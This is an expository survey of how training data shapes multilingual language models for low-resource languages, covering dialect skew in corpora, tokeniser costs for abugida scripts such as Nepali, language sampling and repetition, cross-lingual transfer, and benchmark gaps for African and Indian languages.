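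The one exception was the Lombard portion of CulturaX, where 98% of the text used eastern spelling. But 93% of it was boilerplate, mostly bot-written Wikipedia entries about towns and railway stations, and people had written almost none of it.

Spelling indicates dialect only approximately, because some writers use spelling systems intended for all Lombard speakers and many short examples fit several systems. But the eastern share is so low that reclassifying some examples would probably not remove the imbalance.

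Dialect can also disappear when researchers transcribe speech. *A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects* (Blaschke, Schütze and Plank, 2023) reviewed more than 80 corpora and found that most of the varieties had no written tradition or only a recent one. Some corpora keep the speakers' improvised spelling or use phonetic symbols. Others, including several large collections of Swiss German speech, use a normalised spelling close to standard German. The recordings preserve the dialect, but a model trained only on the normalised transcripts is learning from text much closer to the standard language.

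Mixed-language writing and speech, which linguists call code-switching, is also scarce. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) explains that people mix languages mainly in informal settings, where nobody is likely to archive the result. Speakers in the Basque Country mix Basque and Spanish in both formal and informal conversation, yet *EuskañolDS* (Heredia, Barnes and Soroa, 2025) reports almost no resources for studying this mixing.

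Most available examples of language mixing involve English. *CS-YODAS* (2026) extracted mixed speech in seven main languages from online recordings, and the inserted words were English in 85.6% of the examples. The exact figure is uncertain because about 30% of the examples are probably errors. Arabic differed from the other languages. In 27.6% of its examples, speakers mixed in a language or variety other than English, most often Egyptian Arabic. A developer who relied on mixtures with English would miss much of how Arabic speakers mix languages.

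### Where the words come from

Web pages rarely reveal who wrote them, so researchers usually compare places instead of people. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (Dunn and Adams, 2020) compares the number of words each country contributed to two collections with population figures. The web collection had 16.65 billion words from Common Crawl, assigned to countries by domain endings such as .in for India. The other had 4.14 billion words from Twitter posts sent within 50 kilometres of 10,000 cities.

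| Region | Share of world population | Share of web words | Share of Twitter words |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| East Asia | 22.3% | 13.2% | 2.3% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, without the south | 10.1% | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 19.9% |
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 7.8% |

Dunn and Adams found that Eastern Europe contributed nearly 100 times as many web words per person as South Asia. Their method exaggerates some regional gaps because they had to discard .com sites, whose ending does not identify a country. This explains why North America appears to contribute so little text. The data also omits Indian publishers who use .com.

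The number of words from a country correlated only moderately with its population, at 0.39 for both collections, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Adjusting the population for internet use raised the correlation for the web to 0.49, and adjusting it for income raised the correlation for Twitter to 0.60. The two collections had almost no correlation with each other (0.05), so they over-represent different countries, and a corpus that drew on both could be more balanced than either alone.

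Dunn and Adams also compared the languages in each collection with those in national censuses, counting a language as present if it accounted for at least 5% of a country's words or population. The collections rarely contained a language missing from the census, but in a number of countries they lacked languages that the census recorded. These comparisons require a census that asks about language. The United Nations data had no figures for Brazil, and *Detecting Linguistic Diversity on Social Media* (2025) describes the census as the only source of language data for researchers in New Zealand.

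### Which speakers are writing

Most claims about who writes the text within a country are inferences. City dwellers are more likely to be online than rural people, so they probably write more of it. Dunn and Adams suggest that Twitter represents wealthier populations, because adjusting for income improved the match. But they searched around cities, where people tend to have more money, and a rural search might have given a different result. A comparison between countries also cannot show whether richer people within each country post more.

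Diaspora writers are even harder to count. A domain ending gives a website's location, not its author's. A Somali journalist in Minneapolis who writes for a .so site would count as a writer in Somalia, and one who writes for a .com site would not count at all. Dunn and Adams had the reverse problem with Twitter, where they could not tell whether posts from African countries came from residents or visitors. Emigrants plausibly write a large share of the text in some small languages because they have better internet access, but these comparisons cannot confirm it.

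The evidence about the writers' education is mixed. Public writing requires literacy. *AfriSwitch* (2026), which presents a test set of mixed-language speech from YouTube and podcasts in 16 African languages and varieties, acknowledges that the set favours broadcasts, interviews and people with a media presence, but does not measure the size of that bias. Much of what educated writers produce, however, is missing from the web. *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages* (Antonijević Ubois, 2026) draws on interviews about Serbian with ten scholars and language-technology specialists, whose accounts suggest that copyright restrictions and limited digitisation leave developers dependent on poor web data. Educated people may therefore be over-represented among the authors even though their best-edited work is absent.

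Datasets collected for a specific purpose may not fill the gap. Doğruöz, Sitaram and Yong (2023), in *Representativeness as a Forgotten Lesson for Multilingual and Code-switched Data Collection*, reviewed 68 mixed-language datasets and found that most involved English. The datasets' creators also neglected differences in location, social background and register, and often explained poorly how they had selected the data.

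Relying on social media makes it hard to correct for differences between the writers and the wider population. *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (2025) built its test mostly from Twitter posts and had no information about the writers' ages, locations or language ability, so nobody can reweight the test to match a census.

### Whether cleaner text makes a better model

All this matters less if a model can learn equally well from messy text, and an experiment with Basque suggests that it sometimes can. In *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022) built a corpus called EusCrawl from 33 websites chosen for their good Basque writing. Native speakers then rated 100 documents from EusCrawl and 100 each from CC100 and mC4, two collections filtered from Common Crawl, without knowing each document's source.

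The researchers trained a separate model on each corpus and another on the Basque Wikipedia, then tested them all on the same five tasks. These were identifying a text's topic, its sentiment and its stance on vaccination, finding names, and locating answers to questions.

| Training corpus | Tokens | Documents rated high-quality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EusCrawl | 423 million | 66% | 66.5 |
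| CC100 | 416 million | under 33% | 67.9 |
| mC4 | 1,004 million | under 33% | 67.2 |
| Wikipedia | 66 million | not rated | 58.9 |

CC100 is the fairest comparison with EusCrawl because the two are almost the same size. Readers rated fewer than half as many CC100 documents highly, yet the model trained on CC100 scored 1.4 points higher. That gap is too small to show that CC100 was better, since scores on some tests varied by more than that between repeated runs. But the result makes a large benefit from EusCrawl's cleaner text unlikely on these tasks.

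In *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with 11 European languages. Professional linguists rated 200 paragraphs from each available corpus in each language. Averaged over the seven languages found in all four collections, 84% of the text in MaCoCu and OSCAR was acceptable running text, compared with 79% in CC100 and 64% in mC4. The worst case was Maltese in mC4, where 164 of the 200 paragraphs were in the wrong language.

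They then trained models for five of the languages, and CC100 gave the best results and OSCAR the worst. Higher quality showed no benefit, even after accounting for corpus size. However, each model began as XLM-R, an existing multilingual model that had already learned from CC100, so the four collections did not start on equal terms. CC100 was also only five points behind the cleanest collections in quality, a much smaller gap than in the Basque study.

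In other experiments, cleaning did help, especially where the text was poor. Tatariya and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia before and after filtering, and most scores barely changed even though the filtered versions contained less text. The score for Cebuano, which has millions of articles written by bots, improved by 12%. Acehnese, an Indonesian language, has only 13,000 articles. The filters removed more than half of them, and the score of a model trained from scratch fell by 0.12 on a scale of 0 to 1. When they adapted a model that already knew other languages, the filtered Acehnese text raised the score by 0.08. Poor text may therefore be worth keeping when a model has almost nothing else to learn from.

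Penedo and colleagues found a stronger effect in Swahili. Their model did best after they discarded almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili, starting with those that the language identification tool had given the lowest confidence scores. Kreutzer and colleagues earlier compared 21 languages in a translation system. Translation quality correlated more strongly with the estimated number of good sentences in a language (0.73) than with the total number of sentences (0.66).

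### What the quality tests miss

The Basque and 11-language studies trained models to analyse text rather than write it. To label a review as positive, a model needs to recognise a few telling words, which it can learn from clumsy sentences. A model that writes Basque has to produce every word and ending itself, and may reproduce the clumsiness. Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge that quality may matter more for writing, which they did not test because it is harder to score automatically.

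The languages in these studies also have much more usable text than most. Even the low-rated Basque collections contained hundreds of millions of tokens. The results give little reassurance about a corpus like the Lombard part of HPLT, where seven in eight examples are wrong.

Readers' ratings can also be biased against non-standard language. Artetxe and colleagues asked their annotators to mark a document as faulty if it was not in "standard and correct Basque". By that criterion, a message in dialect is faulty, and one that switches into Spanish halfway through may be too. The linguists in the 11-language study also rated slightly non-standard text below publishable text, although van Noord and colleagues counted both as suitable for training and suggested that models might benefit from non-standard language.

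A corpus can therefore become cleaner and less representative at the same time. EusCrawl consists mainly of news, and the model trained on it scored lowest on sentiment and stance among the models trained on the three large corpora. Artetxe and colleagues attribute this to the use of tweets in those tests. The differences could be due to chance, but they fit the researchers' conclusion that the size of a corpus and its variety of subjects helped the models more than the quality of its text.

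## How the amount of text in a language affects what a model learns

The amount of text in a language affects a model in three ways. A tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, needs examples of a language to cut it efficiently. A sampling rule sets how often the model trains on each language, usually according to how much text there is. All the languages also share one set of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review of earlier research, attributes the performance gaps between languages to these three factors. It reports that the gaps shrink when developers even out these factors across languages, which suggests few languages are inherently hard for a model to learn.

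### Cutting text into tokens

Developers build a tokeniser's vocabulary from a sample of text before they train the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often. If most of the sample is English, most of the joins produce English words, and a Burmese word stays in fragments. Burmese text also starts with more pieces per character, because each Burmese character, like each Amharic one, takes three bytes, while an English letter takes one.

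*Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of the tokeniser for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Chinese needed 1.9 times as many tokens as English, Vietnamese 2.5 times and Burmese 11.7 times. Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet, so script only partly explains the differences.

These ratios matter to users because companies usually charge by the token, and because a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is measured in tokens. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, ran the same professionally translated sentences through the tokenisers of several well-known models. The last column below shows how much Nepali fits into a window of 8,000 tokens, based on their counts. The same window holds 6,200 to 6,500 words of English.

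| Tokeniser | Tokens per English word | Tokens per Nepali word | Nepali words in 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.28 | 10.97 | 730 |
| GPT-4 | 1.24 | 6.98 | 1,150 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.26 | 6.57 | 1,220 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23 | 4.29 | 1,860 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 3.76 | 2,130 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 2.32 | 3,450 |
| BLOOM | 1.25 | 1.72 | 4,650 |

With the GPT-4 tokeniser, a Nepali word takes 5.6 times as many tokens as an English one, so the model's context window holds less than a fifth as many Nepali words. The comparison is rough because Nepali and English words do not carry the same amount of meaning. The newer GPT-4o tokeniser cuts the number of tokens per Nepali word by two-thirds.

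### Why more Nepali text did not help

Regmi et al. built a tokeniser for English and Nepali that needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. They assumed it had been trained on too little Nepali text, so they added more and retrained it. The number of tokens per word did not change, even when they added more text again.

The cause was a rule that many tokenisers inherit from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Before any joining starts, the rule cuts text into words, which it defines as unbroken runs of letters. Nepali is written in an abugida, a type of script in which most vowels are marks attached to a consonant. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, classes these vowel signs as marks, not letters. The rule therefore breaks a word at every vowel sign, so *nepālī*, which has three consonants and three vowel signs, is split into six pieces.

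Byte-pair encoding joins neighbours only within a piece, so it can never repair these breaks. The number of tokens in a text must be at least the number of pieces:

tokens ≥ pieces

Any tokeniser that uses the rule produces an average of at least 4.67 tokens per Nepali word, whatever text its developers train it on. If the rule is changed to count vowel signs as parts of words, the minimum drops to 1.14.

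To test this, the team trained pairs of tokenisers that differed only in the rule. With half the training text in Nepali, the tokeniser with the faulty rule needed 4.78 tokens per word and the one with the corrected rule needed 1.58. When the team raised the Nepali share from 5% to 95%, tokens per word changed by 1.7% for the faulty tokeniser and 33.9% for the corrected one. More text therefore helps a tokeniser only after the rule is fixed. DeepSeek-V3 has a corrected rule but still needs 4.29 tokens per word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to how little text in the Nepali script its developers used.

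All 17 abugida languages in the study had the problem. The faulty rule produced 1.5 times as many pieces as the corrected one in Tibetan, 4 times as many in Bengali and 9 times as many in Thai. Ordinary text in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean and Chinese scripts was unaffected. Modern Arabic and Hebrew prose, which omits most vowel marks, was almost unaffected, but the faulty rule split fully marked sentences into more than six times as many pieces. Scripture and teaching materials often include the marks, and such texts may be most of what a developer has for a small language.

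OpenAI had already corrected the letters-only rule in GPT-4o's tokeniser. In a survey of the most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, 63% of those that could be classified still had it. Many of these models may only ever be used for English, so the figure does not measure how many users the rule harms.

### From tokens to learning

Extra tokens raise costs, but it is less clear how much they hold back learning. Regmi and colleagues trained three models with 268 million parameters each. For the same number of training tokens, the model with the corrected tokeniser predicted new Nepali text 4.4% better than the one with the faulty tokeniser. But it had also trained on more text, because each of its tokens covered more. The third model used the faulty tokeniser but trained on 59% more tokens, enough to cover the same text, and this closed about six-sevenths of the gap. Most of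 the gap therefore came from training on less text for the same cost. The rest could be chance, since the team trained each model only once.

Lee and colleagues compared tokenisers by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same text in 11 languages used in and around Southeast Asia. One tokeniser chose each new merge to help whichever language was compressed worst at that point. This cut the average number of tokens from 1.73 times the English number to 1.24 times. But the model trained with ordinary byte-pair encoding did as well or better on all three multilingual tests and translated better. A tokeniser based on word parts gave the best translations, but it turned the same text into 269 billion tokens instead of 72 billion, and training the model took more than four times as long.

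*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) also found that needing fewer tokens per word did not correspond to better results after fine-tuning. Its three trained models needed between 2.72 and 3.00 tokens per word for Nepali in Latin letters. Fairer tokenisation lowers what speakers pay and lets them fit more text into the context window, but it does not reliably make a model better at their language.

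### How often the model reads each language

A developer who trained on text in its natural proportions would show the model very little of a small language. Most multilingual models therefore sample small languages more often than their share of the text. The standard rule is:

p_i ∝ n_i^α

Here n_i is the amount of text in language i, p_i is that language's share of training, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Training follows the natural proportions at α = 1 and gives every language an equal share at α = 0. Some developers state a "temperature" instead, which is 1/α, so a temperature of 3.3 is an α of about 0.3.

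Suppose a corpus has 99 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Nepali, and the developer can afford to train on 100 billion tokens. At α = 0.3, English gets a weight of 0.99^0.3, or 0.997, and Nepali a weight of 0.01^0.3, or 0.251. The Nepali share of training is then:

0.251 / (0.997 + 0.251) = 20%

The model trains on 20 billion tokens of Nepali drawn from only 1 billion tokens of text, so it goes through all the Nepali about 20 times. It trains on only 80 billion of the 99 billion English tokens.

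| α | Nepali share of training | Times the model reads the Nepali text | Share of the English text it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 3.9 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.1 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 | 81% |
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 51% |

The jump from 1% to 20% depends on the corpus having only two languages. If English made up half the corpus and fifty other languages had 1% each, the same α would raise each of the fifty to only 1.9%, because the extra share would be split among them.

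### What repetition does

A second reading teaches a model less than new text would. After enough readings, the model overfits, which means it starts to memorise particular sentences and gets worse at predicting new text in the language. The usual rule of thumb, from research in 2023, is that up to four readings of a text are nearly as good as the same amount of new text. By that standard, 20 readings of the Nepali text would be far too many.

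But that research repeated the whole corpus, whereas the model in the example reads new English between its readings of the Nepali. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this situation in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. They limited German to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, mixed it with unlimited English, and ran part of the experiment again with French and Swahili. The best number of times to read the German text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, depending on the size of the model and of the German corpus.

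The number of passes through the text also predicted when overfitting would start, regardless of the corpus size and sampling share. Larger models overfitted sooner, but their best predictions of German were still better than those of smaller models. Twenty passes may therefore be about right for a small model and too many for a large one. The limit is lower when a model trains on only one language. *Goldfish* found that more than ten passes through 5 megabytes of text often led to overfitting.

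Sedova and colleagues use a formula for the fading value of repeated text. If U is the amount of text and r the number of readings, its value in fresh text is:

U × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R))]

R sets how slowly the value of repeated text fades, and researchers estimate it from training runs. If R were 10, for example, four readings of a text would be worth as much as new text 3.6 times as long. Twenty readings would be worth 9.5 times the original length and 50 would be worth 10.9 times, so the last 30 readings would add less than 1.5 times the original length.

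Developers settle this trade-off differently depending on which languages matter most to them. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) capped repetition at six readings. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model, tried two ways of favouring small languages and dropped both. Favouring them more strongly improved predictions in the model's low-resource language but clearly worsened them in the high-resource languages, which mattered more to the developers. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a speech recognition project for more than 1,600 languages, prioritised low-resource languages, and its error rates for them were lowest when every language got an equal share.

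Favouring small languages in training also repeats the errors in their text. If half the pages labelled as Lingala are in another language, training on the whole set 20 times repeats those mislabelled pages 20 times as well.

### When other languages help

Cross-lingual transfer can partly make up for a small corpus. The first large attempt to measure it was *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, by Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), who trained more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. For each language, they trained some models only on text in that language and others on the same text plus text from ten other languages. They then estimated how much more or less text in the original language would have produced the same improvement or loss.

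For a language with 1 million tokens of training text, adding text in similar languages helped the model as much as adding up to 33% more text in the language itself. For dissimilar languages, the figure was up to 22%. Grammatical similarity explained most of this difference, and shared vocabulary explained little more. In the best case, 100 million tokens in related languages helped as much as about 330,000 tokens in the language itself, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1, so a developer would use this method only because the other text already exists.

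For languages with 1 billion tokens, adding text from other languages hurt performance as much as removing 63% of their own text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest. Chang and colleagues attributed the loss to limited model capacity because it shrank as models grew. But their largest models had only 45 million parameters, so the results don't show whether the loss would persist at a realistic size.

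Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, extended this work to models of up to 8 billion parameters. They made 774 training runs on a corpus of more than 400 languages and tested the models on 48. To measure transfer, they trained models on equal parts of two languages and counted the tokens each needed to match a single-language model trained on 42 billion. If the second language had no effect, a two-language model would need 84 billion tokens, since only half of them are in the language being tested. A lower count means the second language helped, and a higher count means it interfered. They measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest of a 1,444-pair grid from other training results.

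In pairs such as Spanish and Catalan, or Indonesian and Malay, training on either language improved the model's results in the other. English was among the five most beneficial training languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, more than any other language. A shared script made the most difference, followed by a shared language family. But the average score was negative even for pairs with a common script, so interference was more usual than improvement. The benefit was often one-sided, especially between unrelated languages. Urdu and Pashto had markedly negative scores with every other language.

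Transfer from a closely related language can help a model understand a low-resource language but also cause it to write something closer to the related language. Kamtapuri, a language of North Bengal, shares its script and much of its vocabulary with Bengali. Das, in the *Proceedings of the Second Workshop on Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), found that leading models could translate from Kamtapuri with up to 88% accuracy but never produced its distinctive grammar without examples in the prompt. Even with five examples, they got the grammar right only 10% of the time and replaced much of the vocabulary with Bengali words.

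### When languages crowd each other

Adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at the ones it already covers, an effect researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) reports this effect in models that read text as images and have no token vocabulary. They got worse at their original four languages as more were added, even though the amount of text per language stayed the same. A larger model recovered the loss. The effect is therefore unlikely to come only from tokenisers serving each language less well as the number of languages grows, which had been one suspected cause.

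Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula to the effect. Loss is a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. With K languages, a model of N parameters and D tokens per language:

loss = floor + A × K^0.11 / N^a + B × K^−0.04 / D^b

The floor is the unpredictability of language itself, and A, B, a and b are estimated constants. The positive exponent, 0.11, means that each added language takes up some of the model's capacity. The negative exponent, −0.04, means that the model needs slightly less text in each language because it also learns from the others. The first effect is stronger, but both are mild. To go from K languages to four times as many without losing quality, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, or 32% fewer tokens per language. Training then takes about 3.8 times as much computation.

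This estimate is less useful for the smallest languages because it assumes that every language gets an equal share of training and ignores the effect of repeating text. If a language has only a few million tokens, a model would have to train on them thousands of times to give that language the same share as English.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, by Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), seems to contradict the curse. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. With the other languages in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 of them. At an α of about 0.3, the English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss for the other large languages rose by up to 0.1.

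The two results are compatible because, in natural proportions, the languages ranked 26th to 400th contribute so little text that they do little harm to the others. They do more harm when a developer samples them more heavily, and Foroutan and colleagues attribute part of this to the poor quality of the text in those languages. They also found that adding English did not harm other languages when the amount of non-English text stayed the same, but did when English replaced some of that text.

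*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a successor to *ATLAS*, tested adding capacity through mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each token passes through only one or a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so the model can store more without much more computation per token. The study trained models with 64 combinations of model size, number of experts and number of languages, which ranged from 1 to 200. Going from 12 to 200 languages raised the loss on the original 12 by 0.080 in ordinary models and by 0.014 in models with 32 experts, an increase 83% smaller.

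The averages hid losses in individual languages, however. When the researchers expanded a model from 50 languages to 200, restoring the average performance on the original 50 took 1.92 times as much computing, and 32 of the 50 were still worse off. Restoring all 50 took 2.32 times as much. A developer who reports only the average could therefore claim that adding 150 languages did no harm, even though the model would be slightly worse for speakers of most of the original languages. All these models were small, with at most 590 million parameters active at once in the main experiments, and Dag and colleagues do not say how the extra computing needed would change in a model hundreds of times larger.

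### Small models for single languages

Instead of sharing a model with other languages, a language can have a model trained on it alone. *Goldfish* provides 1,154 such models for its 350 languages, none with more than 125 million parameters. It compares them with four multilingual models, released between 2022 and 2024 and at least 36 times as large, on predicting the second half of a sentence from the first.

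| Multilingual model | Parameters | Languages compared | *Goldfish* better | Word-pair counts better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 4.5 billion | 102 | 60 | 24 |
| XGLM | 7.5 billion | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 46 | 32 | 20 |
| MaLA-500 | 10 billion | 175 | 111 | 11 |

The more surprising results are in the last column, for a program that predicts each token only from the token before it, using a table of how often pairs of tokens occurred. This program beat a neural network with 7.1 billion parameters in 20 of BLOOM's 46 languages.

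The large models were trained on very little text in these languages. BLOOM's 1.6 million megabytes of training data included only 0.07 megabytes of Akan, a language of Ghana with about 8 million speakers. XGLM's training data contained over 7,000 times as much Norwegian as Quechua, although Quechua has more native speakers. The 7.5-billion-parameter XGLM, which covers only 30 fairly well-supported languages, beat the single-language models on 28 of them. The results are therefore better evidence of how poorly the other models' training data represented small languages than of any general advantage in training on one language at a time.

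The small models also did well at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They averaged 78.8% across 74 languages, slightly ahead of versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 with eight times as many parameters. They did badly at reasoning. On a multiple-choice reading test with four options, they scored 28%, where guessing would give 25%, and multilingual models of similar size did no better. On two tests of common sense, the larger Gemma model was ahead by about five points. *Goldfish* suggests that reasoning may depend less on the particular language than grammar does, in which case a model could learn reasoning mostly from English, though it could not learn the grammar of a language such as Akan that way.

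For a developer building a model for one language, fine-tuning a multilingual model on that language usually works better than multilingual or single-language training alone. Longpre and colleagues found that fine-tuning a multilingual model gave better results than training from scratch for runs below 144 billion tokens, and worse results above 283 billion. Repeating 1 billion tokens of text 20 times provides only 20 billion training tokens, so fine-tuning is almost always the better choice for low-resource languages.

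### What extra text can buy

Adding text helps most in languages that have the least of it, because the gains shrink as a corpus grows. Using a bigger model does not make up for a lack of text. When Chang and colleagues trained models of different sizes on only 1 million tokens, the models all did about equally well.

It can even be worth accepting worse text to avoid repetition. Sedova and colleagues used a quality filter to rank an English web corpus, then compared training on the top 1% with training on the top 10%. By the end of a long training run, the best model trained on the top 10% had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. This fits the Basque experiment on text quality, though even the lower-ranked pages were in the right language, and developers cannot count on that with Lombard.

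If people have not written enough text in a language, developers can use a model to generate more. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) warns that such synthetic text needs strict quality control to avoid model collapse, a decline in models trained on other models' output. A more immediate difficulty for a small language is that the model generating the text may barely know it. Devadiga and Chopra, in the same workshop proceedings, report that when general models tried to write Tulu, which has more than 2 million speakers in southern India, 80% of the vocabulary was contaminated by related languages. They reduced this to 5% without retraining by giving the models a description of Tulu grammar, lists of words to avoid and checked synthetic examples. Native speakers validated the results, and 85% of the output was grammatical. The method still needed people who knew Tulu well enough to write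 down its rules and catch mistakes.

Translation is the other common source. BanglaLlama, also in the proceedings, translated 224,000 examples of instructions and answers into Bangla, which has about 240 million native speakers. Writing that many by hand would cost a great deal. Translated examples can teach a model to follow instructions in Bangla, but their questions were originally asked in English.

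Artificial examples may also make a system look better than it is. A project on Zarma, a West African language with more than 5 million speakers, used over 250,000 synthetic and human-made examples to build tools that correct grammar. In automatic tests, the best tool detected 96% of errors, and 79% of its suggestions were right. But native speakers rated its corrections 3 out of 5 on average. One possible reason is that a program's errors are more regular than people's.

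Neither source changes whose language the model has learned. In the earlier example, 70% of online speakers mixed English words into their sentences, compared with 38% of all speakers. If a model trained on the online speakers' messages generated a million more, about 70% of the speakers it imitated would also mix in English.

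## Measured differences in performance between language communities

The best AI models now answer most exam questions correctly in dozens of languages. They do worse on grammar in some of those languages, and open models do badly on questions about everyday life in African countries. Most languages have no tests, so nobody knows how well the models work for their speakers.

### Exam questions in many languages

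Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, averaged 94.0% across 42 languages on Global MMLU. This test translates MMLU, an English set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, into languages including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. The model averaged 93.0% on MILU, which covers English and ten Indian languages and includes questions about local culture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports these results alongside those of three other Anthropic models.

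| Model | Global MMLU, 42 languages | MILU, 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.0% | 89.3% |

Scores were far lower a few years ago. GPT-4 scored 85.5% on the English MMLU questions and 62.0% on a machine translation of them into Telugu, according to OpenAI's technical report from March 2023. In late 2024, the company's o1 model scored about 92% in English and 75% in Yoruba, with the Yoruba questions translated professionally. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, averaged 92.67% on MMLU questions translated into 14 languages other than English, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of the model's system card. Scores on MILU rose just as fast. No model averaged more than 75% when the benchmark was published in 2024.

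An average can't show which languages still lag. A score of 94% across 42 languages could mean 94% in every language, or 96% in 36 and 82% in the other six. Anthropic states that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, but it gives no scores for individual languages, so readers can't calculate the gap between, for example, English and Yoruba.

The scores also show the models at their best, because Anthropic ran both tests at the highest effort setting, which lets a model reason at length before it answers. Many people use cheaper models or settings that give quicker answers. On Global MMLU, the cheaper Sonnet 5 got 11 of every hundred questions wrong, nearly twice as many as Fable 5.1, which got 6 wrong. If the extra errors are mostly in low-resource languages, which the averages would hide, they matter most to the people least able to pay for the more expensive model.

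### Reading a language and writing it

A multiple-choice question tests whether a model understands a language well enough to pick an answer, but the model only has to produce a letter. Models perform worse on tests that require them to judge or write sentences.

TrainAI's *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026) announced M-GATE, a grammar test that linguists designed for 30 languages. In some of these languages, leading models got less than half the test right. TrainAI sells data services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and it promotes the test to businesses choosing a model. But the result fits the Kamtapuri study, in which leading models could translate from the language but usually got its grammar wrong when writing in it.

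Speakers need a model to understand their language for some tasks and to write it for others. Someone who asks a health question in Kamtapuri and can read the answer in Bengali needs only a model that understands Kamtapuri. A teacher who wants Kamtapuri reading exercises for six-year-olds needs a model that can write the language, and a high exam score is almost no evidence that it can.

### African-language tests

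The most detailed comparisons with English come from test suites built for African languages. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) contains three sets of English questions that people translated into 17 languages, including Hausa, Wolof and Vai. The first set tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The second consists of school arithmetic word problems, and the third is a selection of MMLU questions.

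In a test of 16 models, scores in African languages were well below those in English and French. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored far below commercial ones. The best open model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, scored 63% as high as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Gemma did better when the researchers machine-translated the questions into English first. Translation didn't improve the model's arithmetic, so it must have been able to solve some problems that it could not read properly in the original language. A test in Wolof therefore measures both reading and reasoning, and a low score doesn't show which of them the model lacks. If a model already reasons well and only reads Wolof badly, a good translation system may help its users sooner than a new model would.

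*AfroBench*, by Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2025), combines 22 datasets in 64 African languages, covering 15 tasks that include both understanding and writing. It found large performance gaps between English and African languages on most tasks, and scores also varied with how much text was available in each language.

Both suites tested models that companies have since replaced, so they are a better guide to where the gaps were than to how wide they are now. More recently, the developer Pleias and the mobile operators' association GSMA released a language identification tool called CommonLingua. They said frontier models are roughly 30 percentage points less accurate on African content than on major world languages, according to tech.africa's *Pleias, GSMA release CommonLingua for 61 African languages*. They have a rival product to promote, but GPT-5's results on CommonLID show a similar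 gap of 25 points.

Naming a language is a narrow task, and a model can answer a question in Luganda without being able to identify the language. The 30-point figure therefore does not measure a gap in general ability.

### Questions about local life

An exam translated into Yoruba still tests knowledge of the curriculum it was written for. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), who built Global MMLU, found that 28% of the original English MMLU questions required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that required knowledge of geography, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. A student in Ibadan may care little whether a model knows the US constitution, and the translated test would not show whether the model knew anything about Nigerian land law.

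INCLUDE, a test covering 44 languages, avoids some of this by taking its questions from local exams written in each language. In the Hacker News discussion *System Card*, a commenter listed results from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 document as 90.5% on INCLUDE and 93.2% on Global MMLU. Anthropic later published 93.6% for Global MMLU, so both of the commenter's figures are best treated as approximate. The lower INCLUDE score may reflect missing local knowledge, but the two tests also differ in languages and difficulty.

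Native speakers wrote all of *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a test of 7,500 question-and-answer pairs in 15 languages from 12 African countries. Each pair is in both English and an African language, and is available as both text and speech. Some questions are about a picture. For example, a model might have to name a dish or a garment without any options to choose from.

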